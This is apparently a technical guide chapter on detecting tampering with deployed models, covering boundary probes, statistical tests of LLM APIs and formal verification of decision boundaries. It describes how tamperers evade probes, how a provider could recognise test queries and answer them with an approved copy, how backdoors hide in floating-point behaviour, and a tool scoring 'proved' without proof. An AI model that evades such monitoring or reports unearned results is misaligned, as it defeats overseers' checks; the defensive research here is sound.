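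The same pair of probes can also detect changes to other parts of the system. The first probe represents an income of 69,000 and a debt of 30,000. If someone changes the preprocessing code to divide debts by 100,000 instead of 50,000, the model receives (0.69, 0.3) and approves the loan. Lowering the threshold to −0.7 also changes the decision on this probe to approval.

A tester can find a probe using only the model's answers. She starts with one refused applicant and one approved applicant and tests the point halfway between them. If the model approves that point, the boundary lies between it and the refused applicant, so she next tests the point halfway between those two. Ten steps narrow the gap about a thousandfold.

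A tamperer who knows the probes can work around them. Suppose he changes the debt weight to −1 and the constant in the score from −0.2 to −0.6. Both probes get the same scores as before, because he has rotated the boundary about the point between them, but an applicant at (1, 0.8) goes from refused to approved. A second pair of probes elsewhere on the boundary, at (0.19, 0.2) and (0.21, 0.2), would reveal the change, because the tampered model refuses both. The tester should spread her probes along the boundary and keep them secret.

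Even then, a change that affects a single bank account may not move the boundary near any probe. Only a proof that covers every input can rule out such a change.

### How researchers choose probes for image classifiers

A photograph has thousands of pixels, so a tester can't draw the boundary and place probes by eye. She needs a method for finding sensitive inputs, and Le Merrer and Trédan calculate how many queries a good method saves. If a change to the model flips each probe with probability p, independently of the others, s probes detect it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s, the same formula as for rechecking a random sample of answers. A 99% chance of detection takes 7 probes if p is 50% and 459 if p is 1%. (Le Merrer and Trédan round down to 6 and 458.) Assuming independence is optimistic, because probes bunched along one stretch of the boundary tend to flip together or not at all.

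An early method measures how strongly the model's output depends on its weights, then alters an ordinary picture to increase that dependence. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) calls the altered pictures sensitive samples. The model's owner makes them using her own copy of the model.

1. Start with an ordinary photograph.
2. Calculate how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. The sum of the squares of these numbers is the sensitivity.
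3. Adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the sensitivity.
4. Repeat until the sensitivity stops rising or the picture no longer looks enough like the original.

A single picture often isn't enough to detect tampering. A picture that leaves a unit at zero can't reveal a change to the weights that multiply that unit's output, just as loan applicants with small debts can't reveal a change to the weight on h2. He and colleagues therefore made 100 sensitive samples and chose from them one at a time, each time taking the picture that activated the most units not yet covered. In a face recognition model, ten pictures chosen this way activated 80.5% of the 4,096 units tracked.

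They tested the pictures on a version of this model retrained to respond to a hidden trigger. One picture detected the tampering 94.1% of the time, two detected it 99.8% of the time, and three always did. For a traffic sign model altered to misread stop signs, two sensitive samples detected the change almost every time, while two ordinary pictures detected it 10.6% of the time. Storing an image classifier's weights in 8 bits instead of 32 was harder to detect. One picture detected it half the time, and it took five to detect it more than 99% of the time.

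Those results used only the model's top answer. When the model also returned its second and third choices, one picture was enough in all of these tests. A customer negotiating with a supplier should therefore ask for scores or ranked answers. Le Merrer and Trédan note, however, that suppliers have a reason to withhold them, because detailed scores make a model easier to steal.

*TamperNN*, by Le Merrer and Trédan, compared three ways of choosing probes. The simplest fills an image with random black and white pixels, on the theory that training constrains the boundary only near realistic pictures. Another makes small random changes to all the weights of a trusted copy and keeps the test pictures that the altered copy classifies differently. The third makes the smallest change that moves a picture just across the boundary.

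On three networks that read handwritten digits, each change tried, including retraining and rounding the weights, altered the answers for fewer than 2% of ordinary test pictures. Pictures pushed across the decision boundary did best overall, with answers changing for up to 86% of them. The random pixels did surprisingly well for a method that requires no access to the model. After a backdoor was planted, answers changed for about 45% of them, compared with 5% of ordinary pictures.

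Le Merrer and Trédan also looked for the point where their probes stopped working by setting more and more of the smallest weights to zero. With only a few weights zeroed, the model's accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points and none of the 100 probes flipped. With slightly fewer zeroed, its accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures was exactly the same as the original model's. A tester who sees only the model's answers may be unable to detect such a change.

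Methods that need a trusted copy of the model work for its owner, but not for a customer without one. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) creates test pictures using only the model's answers. Its software compresses a picture into a short code, then alters the code slightly and rebuilds the picture until the model's answer changes. It keeps natural-looking pictures from near that point. An independent server holds a large pool of them and gives each customer a fresh set, so that nobody can prepare for the test by studying an earlier set. In the paper's tests, fewer than ten queries were enough to detect every change.

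Steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting (SDBF), a method from 2025, also takes into account how steep the boundary is. It uses inputs whose leading answers have large, nearly equal scores, because a small change to the model should then affect the result more. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) compared SDBF with older methods on 270 altered image classifiers in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. The last column applies Le Merrer and Trédan's formula to the results of that comparison.

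| Type of input | Answers that changed | Queries for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49% | 7 |
| PublicCheck | 29% | 14 |
| Sensitive samples | 13% | 34 |
| Ordinary pictures | 7% | 63 |

Sensitive samples did far worse here than in He and colleagues' own tests. Hoque and colleagues used different networks and a wider mix of changes, including flipping a few bits. A buyer therefore shouldn't rely on a vendor's advertised detection rate unless it covers the kind of tampering she is worried about. The ranking in the table is more informative than the exact percentages, but it assumes that the supplier answers every query honestly.

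### Comparing answers that vary

A language model's output is usually partly random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't show that the model has changed. The tester has to collect many answers and check whether they come from the same distribution as before.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends about 25 prompts to the service, collects about ten answers to each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. To measure how similar two answers are, she counts the positions where they have the same token or character. She then calculates

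difference = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, so the difference is close to zero. To check whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester pools the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, she concludes that the models differ.

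In simulations with rounded weights and with watermarks (hidden statistical marks in the text), the test typically detected the change 77.4% of the time. It also detected retraining more than half the time after only 42 training steps. The prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages, but the test worked even when the model had been retrained only on computer code. Retraining a model on one subject seems to change its answers on others, so testers may be able to detect tampering without knowing what the tamperer wanted.

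In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. Each was supposed to run one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, but 11 gave answers that didn't match the ones those weights produce. One provider's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as another company's model did. Each test cost less than a dollar.

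The main obstacle is getting a trusted copy of the model to compare against. If the model's weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service's answers today with its earlier ones, which shows whether the model has changed but not whether it was the right model to begin with. When the suspect is a reseller, the customer can compare its answers with those from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test this way on three unofficial resellers, and the answers one of them sold as GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

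Some services return text along with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a customer can learn a lot from these values. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

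These numbers vary slightly from one request to the next because of the rounding described in the previous section, so the test compares averages. For each token, it calculates the average log probability in the old samples and in the new samples, then finds the gap between the two. The test result is the mean of these gaps. To see how large that mean would be by chance, the tester shuffles the samples between the old and new groups and recalculates it.

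Chauvin and colleagues applied the log-probability test to 290 altered versions of five models. The test reached an AUC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of retraining. Gao and colleagues' test reached only 0.670 on the same versions, many of which differed very little from the originals. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the log-probability test and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

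The low cost let them monitor 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, and they found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so there was usually no way to confirm a suspected change.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, return log probabilities. Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from some models accessed through OpenRouter.

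### Prompts with two tied answers

For the remaining endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues developed the B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) test, which applies the boundary probe to language models and needs only the text of their answers.

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score. Most prompts therefore produce the same first token every time. But for a few prompts, the two best tokens have scores so close that rounding determines which is higher, and the customer sometimes sees one and sometimes the other. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs.

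To see why they are so sensitive, suppose that only two tokens matter, that their scores differ by d, and that the temperature is τ. The probability of the first token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

If the scores are tied, d is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose someone alters the model slightly and d becomes 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take tens of thousands of queries. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears and a handful of queries will reveal the change.

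Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this for very small changes to the weights. They measure how easy a change is to detect by a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, where a higher value means that fewer queries are needed. For two tokens, their formula reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) · g² / τ²

where g is how fast the gap between the two scores grows as the weights change. Lowering the temperature makes 1/τ² enormous. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so SNR grows without limit. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero even faster than 1/τ² grows, and SNR falls to zero. A change too small to alter which token is ahead is then practically invisible. The result requires that the change affects the two scores differently, which Chauvin and colleagues show is true of almost every direction in which the weights could move.

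In practice, the customer does the following.

1. She sends a large number of very short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows.
2. She keeps the prompts that produced more than one first token.
3. She sends each of these another 50 times and records which tokens appear and how often.
4. Later, she sends each one a few more times. If a token has vanished or a new one has appeared, the model may have changed.

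With so few samples in the last step, false alarms are a real concern. An unchanged model that gives two answers equally often can still give the same one several times running, just as a fair coin can. With n samples, the probability that one of the two answers fails to appear is 2 × (1/2)^n. For 3 samples this is 25%, and for 10 samples it is 0.2%. A customer who checked one prompt every hour would get about six false alarms a day with 3 samples, but only about one every three weeks with 10. (The 50 samples at the start add almost nothing to these figures.)

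Chauvin and colleagues kept to three samples per prompt but used five prompts and averaged the results. If each prompt has two equally likely answers, the chance that an unchanged model's three samples agree on every prompt is less than 0.1%. Spreading queries over several prompts also detected more changes than using the same number on one.

B3IT was tested on nine models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights, altered by retraining, removing weights or adding random noise. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year. The next-best method that uses only text, Gao and colleagues' test at zero temperature, reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of retraining was 0.87.

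These experiments didn't include edited system prompts, so they don't show directly whether B3IT would have caught the change to Grok. It probably would have if the new instructions affected the first token of answers to unrelated prompts. B3IT might not detect an instruction that matters only when a certain topic comes up.

Border inputs were easy to find on real services, where Chauvin and colleagues found at least one for 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different, larger one. Checking hourly would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

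B3IT's random prompts suit a customer who buys general access to a language model. If a service accepts only loan applications, someone testing it would have to find applications for which "approved" and "refused" are nearly tied. This could take more searching, but it would test the decisions that matter to the tester.

### What an alarm can mean

None of these tests shows why an answer changed. He and colleagues note that sensitive samples can't tell an authorised update from tampering, so the owner has to make new ones after every update. A new graphics card or software version can also set off an alarm.

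Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 illustrate how harmless causes can look like tampering and how real problems can escape the tests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

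Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, a bug in the compiler that translates programs for the chips, could exclude the most likely token from selection. None of the faults changed the models' weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout.

Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the right final answer. User complaints led to the investigation. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

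An outside test might not have caught the misrouting sooner. Chauvin and colleagues' daily check sends 15 requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is an 11% chance that at least one of the 15 does, and a single odd answer hardly changes the average. At 16%, the chance rises to 93%, but most of the answers would still come from the right servers. Anthropic's system tended to keep a user on the same server, so some customers would have seen far more bad answers and others none. Tests like these work best when a change affects every request. Tampering is much harder to detect when it alters only one server in a hundred, or only the answers to certain customers.

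After an alarm, the customer should first repeat the test over several days, because a passing fault will usually disappear. Chauvin and colleagues required a change to last at least four days. If the change persists, she can look for an announced update and ask the supplier to explain the change. For a decision system, she should stop relying on the old approval until she gets an answer, because an unexplained update may affect her applicants as much as an attack would.

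She can't rely on the supplier's version number, though it would be easier to check, because such labels are a poor guide to what is running. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a claim about a model's safety is useful only if people can later tell which system it was about. They call this property referential stability, and they tested whether OpenAI's most detailed label, a code called the system fingerprint, provides it.

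Over two months in 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names, always sending the same prompt with the same settings from the same account. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even the names that include a date, which customers take to mean a fixed version. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers.

The new codes don't prove that OpenAI kept changing its models, because the code covers the servers and software as well as the weights, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what it means. A customer who treated every new code as a sign of tampering would be investigating constantly, but the dated model name alone wouldn't reveal any of the changes behind it. OpenAI has marked the code as outdated and left it out of its newer interface.

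Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that testing from outside can detect unintended changes but can't prove a model's identity to someone who suspects the provider of cheating. They recommend proving identity through attestation, which requires the provider's cooperation.

### When the provider expects to be tested

All the detection rates so far assume that the provider treats a probe like any other query. If a dishonest provider can recognise the probes, it can answer them with a copy of the approved model and use the altered model for all other queries, so the customer's tests will all pass.

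Designers of probes have known about this risk from the start. He et al. wanted their probe pictures to look like ordinary ones, and Wang et al. made this one of PublicCheck's main requirements. But Hoque et al. proved that disguise has a limit. The more likely tampering is to change the model's answers to a set of probes, compared with its answers to ordinary inputs, the easier it must be to tell the two apart, even if the probes look natural to a person.

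In tests against a provider that knew which method the customer was using, five specialised methods, including sensitive samples, PublicCheck and SDBF, all needed more queries than ordinary pictures did. For a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed answers, the customer needed 221 queries with ordinary pictures and 2,589 with the best of the five methods. SDBF, which had been the most sensitive when the provider was honest, needed at least 708,000.

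Keeping the choice of method secret can help, but not reliably. In the most favourable case, where the provider had prepared for a different method, the customer needed only 66 queries. Hoque and colleagues found this advantage in only a small subset of the combinations they tried. They also designed probes that were harder to recognise, but the model's answers to these changed hardly more often than its answers to ordinary pictures. The customer needed 216 queries with these probes, a saving of five.

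Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers that return a single answer, so their figures don't apply directly to B3IT or to a loan model. But their general argument doesn't depend on the inputs being images, and B3IT's very short random prompts don't look much like ordinary queries. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might try to identify monitoring queries, but they think the damage to its reputation if customers found out would discourage it.

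Which test inputs the customer should use depends on whom she suspects. If she is worried about accidents, unannounced updates or an intruder who has altered the model without the supplier's knowledge, nobody is filtering her queries, so a few boundary probes a day are inexpensive and effective. If she suspects the supplier itself, which could filter her queries, she should use ordinary inputs and plan for more of them.

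A lender that holds a trusted copy of its model already has the best ordinary inputs, which are its real applications. It can recompute a random sample of the supplier's decisions, as the previous section described, and choose the sample only after receiving those decisions. This still works poorly against tampering that affects very few applicants.

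## Proving how a model decides: formal verification of decision boundaries

Formal verification checks a model's decisions for every input in a stated set, not only the inputs that someone testing the model from outside happens to try. A program called a verifier takes the model's weights and a rule about its decisions. It then proves that the model obeys the rule for every input in the set, finds a counterexample (an input for which the model breaks the rule), or runs out of time without doing either.

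A verifier needs the model's weights, so a customer who sees only a supplier's answers can't use one. Someone also has to write the rule that the verifier checks.

### Four kinds of rule

A specification states precisely what must be true of a model's output for every input in a given set. The approved loan model satisfies all four specifications below. The last column shows what happens after a tamperer changes the weight on excess debt from −3 to −1.

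| Kind of rule | Example for the loan model | After the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness around a point | Everyone within 0.04 of (0.8, 0.8) on both figures gets the same decision as the applicant at (0.8, 0.8) | Still holds |
| Monotonicity | More debt never turns a refusal into an approval | Still holds |
| Fairness | Two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision | Still holds |
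| Forbidden region | Nobody with an income of at most 0.8 and a debt of at least 0.7 gets a loan | Broken |

Robustness matters most for image classifiers, where a tiny change to a photograph can produce a wrong answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines robustness as every input in a small neighbourhood getting the same label as the input at the centre. The tampered loan model passes a robustness check because it approves every applicant in the neighbourhood, when it should refuse them all. To catch this, the lender has to include the expected answer in the rule, so that everyone near (0.8, 0.8) must be refused.

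Both models obey the monotonicity rule because both penalise debt. Lowering the threshold wouldn't break the rule either. Checking the rule would reveal a change in the debt weight from −3 to +1, since an applicant with no income would then be refused a loan with a debt of 0.4 but granted one with a debt of 1.

The fairness rule holds trivially, before and after the tampering, because the loan model has no input for sex. If a model did have that input, even an untampered version might break the rule for a few unusual applicants, so a count of violations would be more useful than a yes or no. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that estimates how many inputs satisfy or break a rule, within a chosen margin of error and at a chosen confidence level. One test measured how often changing a single sensitive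 feature altered the prediction of a model trained on census data. The tool produced an estimate within 24 hours for 97.1% of 1,056 problems about robustness, backdoors and fairness. However, it handled only networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and those tested had at most 51,410 parameters (weights and constants).

### Proving a forbidden region by hand

The forbidden region contains everyone with an income from 0 to 0.8 and a debt from 0.7 to 1. Three steps prove that the approved model refuses them all.

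1. x1 − 0.5·x2 is largest when income is as high as possible and debt as low as possible. That gives 0.8 − 0.35, so h1 is at most 0.45.
2. x2 − 0.4 is at least 0.3, so h2 is at least 0.3.
3. The score is therefore at most 2·0.45 − 3·0.3 − 0.2, which is −0.2.

So the decision boundary never enters the region. With the weight of −1, the same steps give only an upper bound of +0.4 on the score. This doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a bound can be higher than any score the model reaches. But running the tampered model on (0.8, 0.7) gives +0.4, so that applicant is a counterexample, which anyone with the model can confirm in one run.

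The rule should refer to the decision, because a rule about the score alone would still hold if someone lowered the threshold. If the threshold drops to −0.7, the applicant at (0.8, 0.7) gets a loan despite her score of −0.2, which breaks the rule that nobody in the region gets one.

The rule can still miss smaller changes. A weight of −2.5 gives the applicant at (0.8, 0.7) a score of −0.05, so the model still refuses everyone in the region. The model breaks the rule only once the weight reaches about −2.33. A stricter rule could follow the approved boundary and forbid loans to anyone whose debt exceeds 0.4 and whose income is below 2·x2 − 0.5, which would catch any reduction in the penalty. The strictest rule would require the model to make exactly the same decisions as the approved one, and checking it means comparing the two models.

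### Interval bounds, linear bounds and splitting

The hand proof used interval bounds, the simplest method that verifiers use. The verifier takes the lowest and highest value of each input, then calculates the same for each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the model.

Interval bounds happen to be exact for the loan model, because the two effects of extra debt both reduce the score. They do worse when the same input pushes the output in opposite directions. Take

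y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so interval bounds put y between −0.5 and 1. To reach −0.5, though, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. In fact y rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there. The rule that y never exceeds 0.6 is true, but interval bounds can't prove it.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved, and complete if it can prove every true one. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, so a verifier that uses them can fail to prove a true specification. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that loose bounds lead to such "stupid mistakes", although the general approach works well in practice.

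Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each value depends on x. When the verifier can't tell whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, it encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. Here

α·(x − 0.5) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5·x

for any slope α between 0 and 1. ReLU(x) is just x in this range, so y lies between 0.5·x and x − α·(x − 0.5). The first of these is never below 0. The second reaches 1 if α is 0 and 0.75 if α is 0.5, but if α is 1 it is always 0.5. With the best slope, then, the bounds are exactly right.

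Many verifiers use shapes called zonotopes, which amounts to giving both lines the same slope (0.5 in this example). *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a zonotope passes exactly through a layer's multiplications and additions, so the bounds loosen only at steps such as ReLU.

In a large network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer, and even the best slopes may not give tight enough bounds. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases according to the sign of a ReLU's input. The ReLU is linear in each case, so neither case needs a pair of lines. In the example, if x − 0.5 is negative, the second ReLU is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 0.5. If x − 0.5 is positive, y is x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5.

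This method, branch and bound, splits a case again whenever its bounds are too loose. For ReLU networks it is complete, given enough time, because eventually no uncertain signs remain. With 300 units there could be 2^300 cases, too many to check, but in practice good bounds settle most branches early. On a set of small aircraft networks, *Out of the Shadows* (2025) reports an average of 1,611 cases and 0.7 seconds per question. The worst question needed 133,438 cases and took up to 32.5 seconds. When inputs that couldn't break the rule were discarded before each further split, the average fell to about 650 cases and the longest time halved.

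### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

Much of the field began with those aircraft networks, called ACAS Xu. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and recommends a turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for checking whether such networks obey given rules. It extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs, and split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Some of the original checks took days, and some runs never finished.

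Today's verifiers answer the same questions in minutes or less. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for tools that each had 116 seconds per question on a rented cloud machine. Three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 16 sets of problems in the competition's main track. The 2026 main track had 24. α,β-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its linear bounds automatically and then uses branch and bound, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

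| Problem set | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
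| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN found proofs for all 18 questions about VGG16, the largest network, but each concerned small changes to a single photograph. It answered fewer than two thirds of the questions about vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply intermediate values together as well as adding them, which makes tight bounds much harder to find.

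A credit model with a handful of inputs is more like ACAS Xu than an image classifier. The lender can ask about every possible applicant in a region of the input space, rather than only those similar to one applicant, and has a good chance of getting an answer within minutes. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 questions.

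The lender may find that its model breaks the rule, however. In the competition's second track, all 50 monotonicity properties tested on ACAS Xu networks had counterexamples. Ordinary training doesn't make a network monotonic, so a lender that wants to prove that more debt never helps an applicant will probably have to design or train the model to follow that rule. It should do this before approving the model, because if the approved version already breaks the rule, a later violation won't show that someone tampered with it.

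Memory is another limit, because the usual software has to fit all the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines onto one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods from the training of large models to spread them across several GPUs. This helps with larger models but doesn't tighten loose bounds.

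### Why no verifier is fast on every network

A counterexample is quick to check but can be very hard to find. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that, for ReLU networks, proving monotonicity or a common form of fairness is exactly as hard as proving that an output stays within a range. All three problems are co-NP-complete, which means that they are among the hardest problems for which a single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim. Wurm also shows that existing range checkers can answer the monotonicity and fairness questions without modification once the questions are translated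 into the right form, so a lender would not need a new checker for them.

Searching for a backdoor is harder. It means checking whether some trigger produces the attacker's answer on every input that contains it. No single input can show that a model has no backdoor, because it may rule out one trigger and leave all the others. Wurm proves that this problem is one level harder than checking robustness when the trigger is made of values from a fixed list. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, no manageable number of robustness checks can replace the search. Cryptographers have separately shown how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can find.

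The hardest of these questions is whether any small change to the weights could make the model break a rule. When the weights are unknown as well as the input, the calculation multiplies unknowns by each other instead of by known weights. Wurm proves that this makes verification much harder, even if each weight can change only slightly and even for networks with no ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to check.

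The debt weight at which the forbidden-region rule starts to fail, about −2.33, was easy to calculate because only one weight was changing. There is no such shortcut when thousands of weights change at once. The lender can't expect one proof to cover every possible edit to the model, so it has to prove the rule for one exact version and use hashes to detect any change to that version.

### How far language models can be covered

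A rule for a language model would ideally cover every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every one. A proof is feasible only for a set of texts with structure the verifier can use, such as all sentences that fit a certain pattern.

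One such set contains every version of a sentence made by replacing some of its words with synonyms. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for proving fairness and robustness over such substitutions. This could suit a language model that classifies short applications, but it wouldn't cover a complete rewrite of the text.

Proofs about even small language models are still weak. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The goal was to prove that the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier words it draws on, would treat every slightly altered version of a text's numerical representation the same way as the original. In the second of the model's 12 layers, the new method succeeded in 47.9% of 480 cases for very small alterations, compared with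 0.2% for the linear bounds of CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. These proofs cover the workings of an early layer, not the model's final answer, and many current models are hundreds of times larger.

Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 proposal from the developers of another verifier, NeuralSAT, for extending zonotopes to large GPT models.

The competition's sentence filters suggest a more practical arrangement, in which a large language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One filter, for example, recognises when somebody is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks that every point in a box around several paraphrases gets the right label. The proof covers only the small network, and the language model could still map an unexpected phrase to a point outside every box.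 A lender could use the same design, with a language model extracting the income and debt from an application and a small verified model making the decision. Somebody would still have to check the extracted figures.

### Real numbers and the machine's numbers

Most verifiers prove rules about a model that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers, and their rounding can change a decision. One rule might be that everyone with an income of at least 0.3 and a debt of at most 0.4 gets a loan. In exact arithmetic, h1 is at least 0.1 and h2 is 0, so the score is at least 0 and the rule holds.

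The applicant at (0.3, 0.4) has a score of exactly 0, which is just enough for approval. A program that uses 64-bit numbers calculates h1 as 0.09999999999999998, gets a score slightly below 0, and refuses her. A program that uses 32-bit numbers happens to round the other way and approves her. The weights and the proof are the same in both cases.

For a small model, the lender can solve this by proving the rule with a margin. The highest score in the forbidden region is −0.2, and rounding error is too small to raise it to the approval threshold, so the proof that nobody there gets a loan still holds. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* covers bounds on the effect of quantisation, which are useful in the same way. If quantising the model changes no score in the region by more than 0.01, the rule still holds for the quantised version.

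A deliberate attack is more serious than accidental rounding errors. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can bound a network's exact output correctly and still be wrong about the output of the deployed program. They also built networks that behaved well in theory but differently on machines that calculated in a particular order or precision. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Checking more inputs against the theoretical network wouldn't have helped, because the trigger is a feature of the machine, not the input.

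The lender therefore has to approve the hardware as well as the software versions and numerical format already in the manifest, and use attestation to check that none of them has changed. It should also be suspicious if a model from an outside supplier has strangely large weights or layers that seem to do nothing, although a well-designed attack might show neither sign. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative. It stores values as whole numbers, and adding these gives the same result in any order, provided that none grows too large for the format. A lender that already runs an integer version of its model for zero-knowledge proofs could verify that version and avoid most of the problem.

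### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. In the 2026 competition, tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one, but eight of the 13 still gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, mainly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of problems where the designers had hidden the counterexamples.

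Vibecheck, which came second overall, had none. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The result is impressive, but the competition can't detect every false proof. For most questions, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept a claim of proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

A program can do well under this rule without proving anything. SobolBox samples many inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. It got full marks on two sets of problems, although its developer describes such answers as unsound.

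A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The designers of the question set had already removed most of the questions with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" could have scored just as well. ACT's method may be better, but this score doesn't show that, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

Counterexamples don't have this problem, because the organisers can run the model on them. In 2026 they tightened the check, so the input must now satisfy the rule's conditions exactly. If the output breaks the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a rival tool that claimed a proof.

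A lender can partly protect itself by running two unrelated verifiers. It is better for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a second, much simpler program can check. For the forbidden region, the proof needs only two cases because h2 is always positive there.

- If h1 is positive, the score equals 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 1. Take 2 times the condition x1 ≤ 0.8 and 4 times the condition x2 ≥ 0.7. Together they give a score of at most 1.6 − 2.8 + 1, or −0.2.
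- If h1 is zero, the score equals 1 − 3·x2. Take 3 times the condition x2 ≥ 0.7. This gives a score of at most −1.1.

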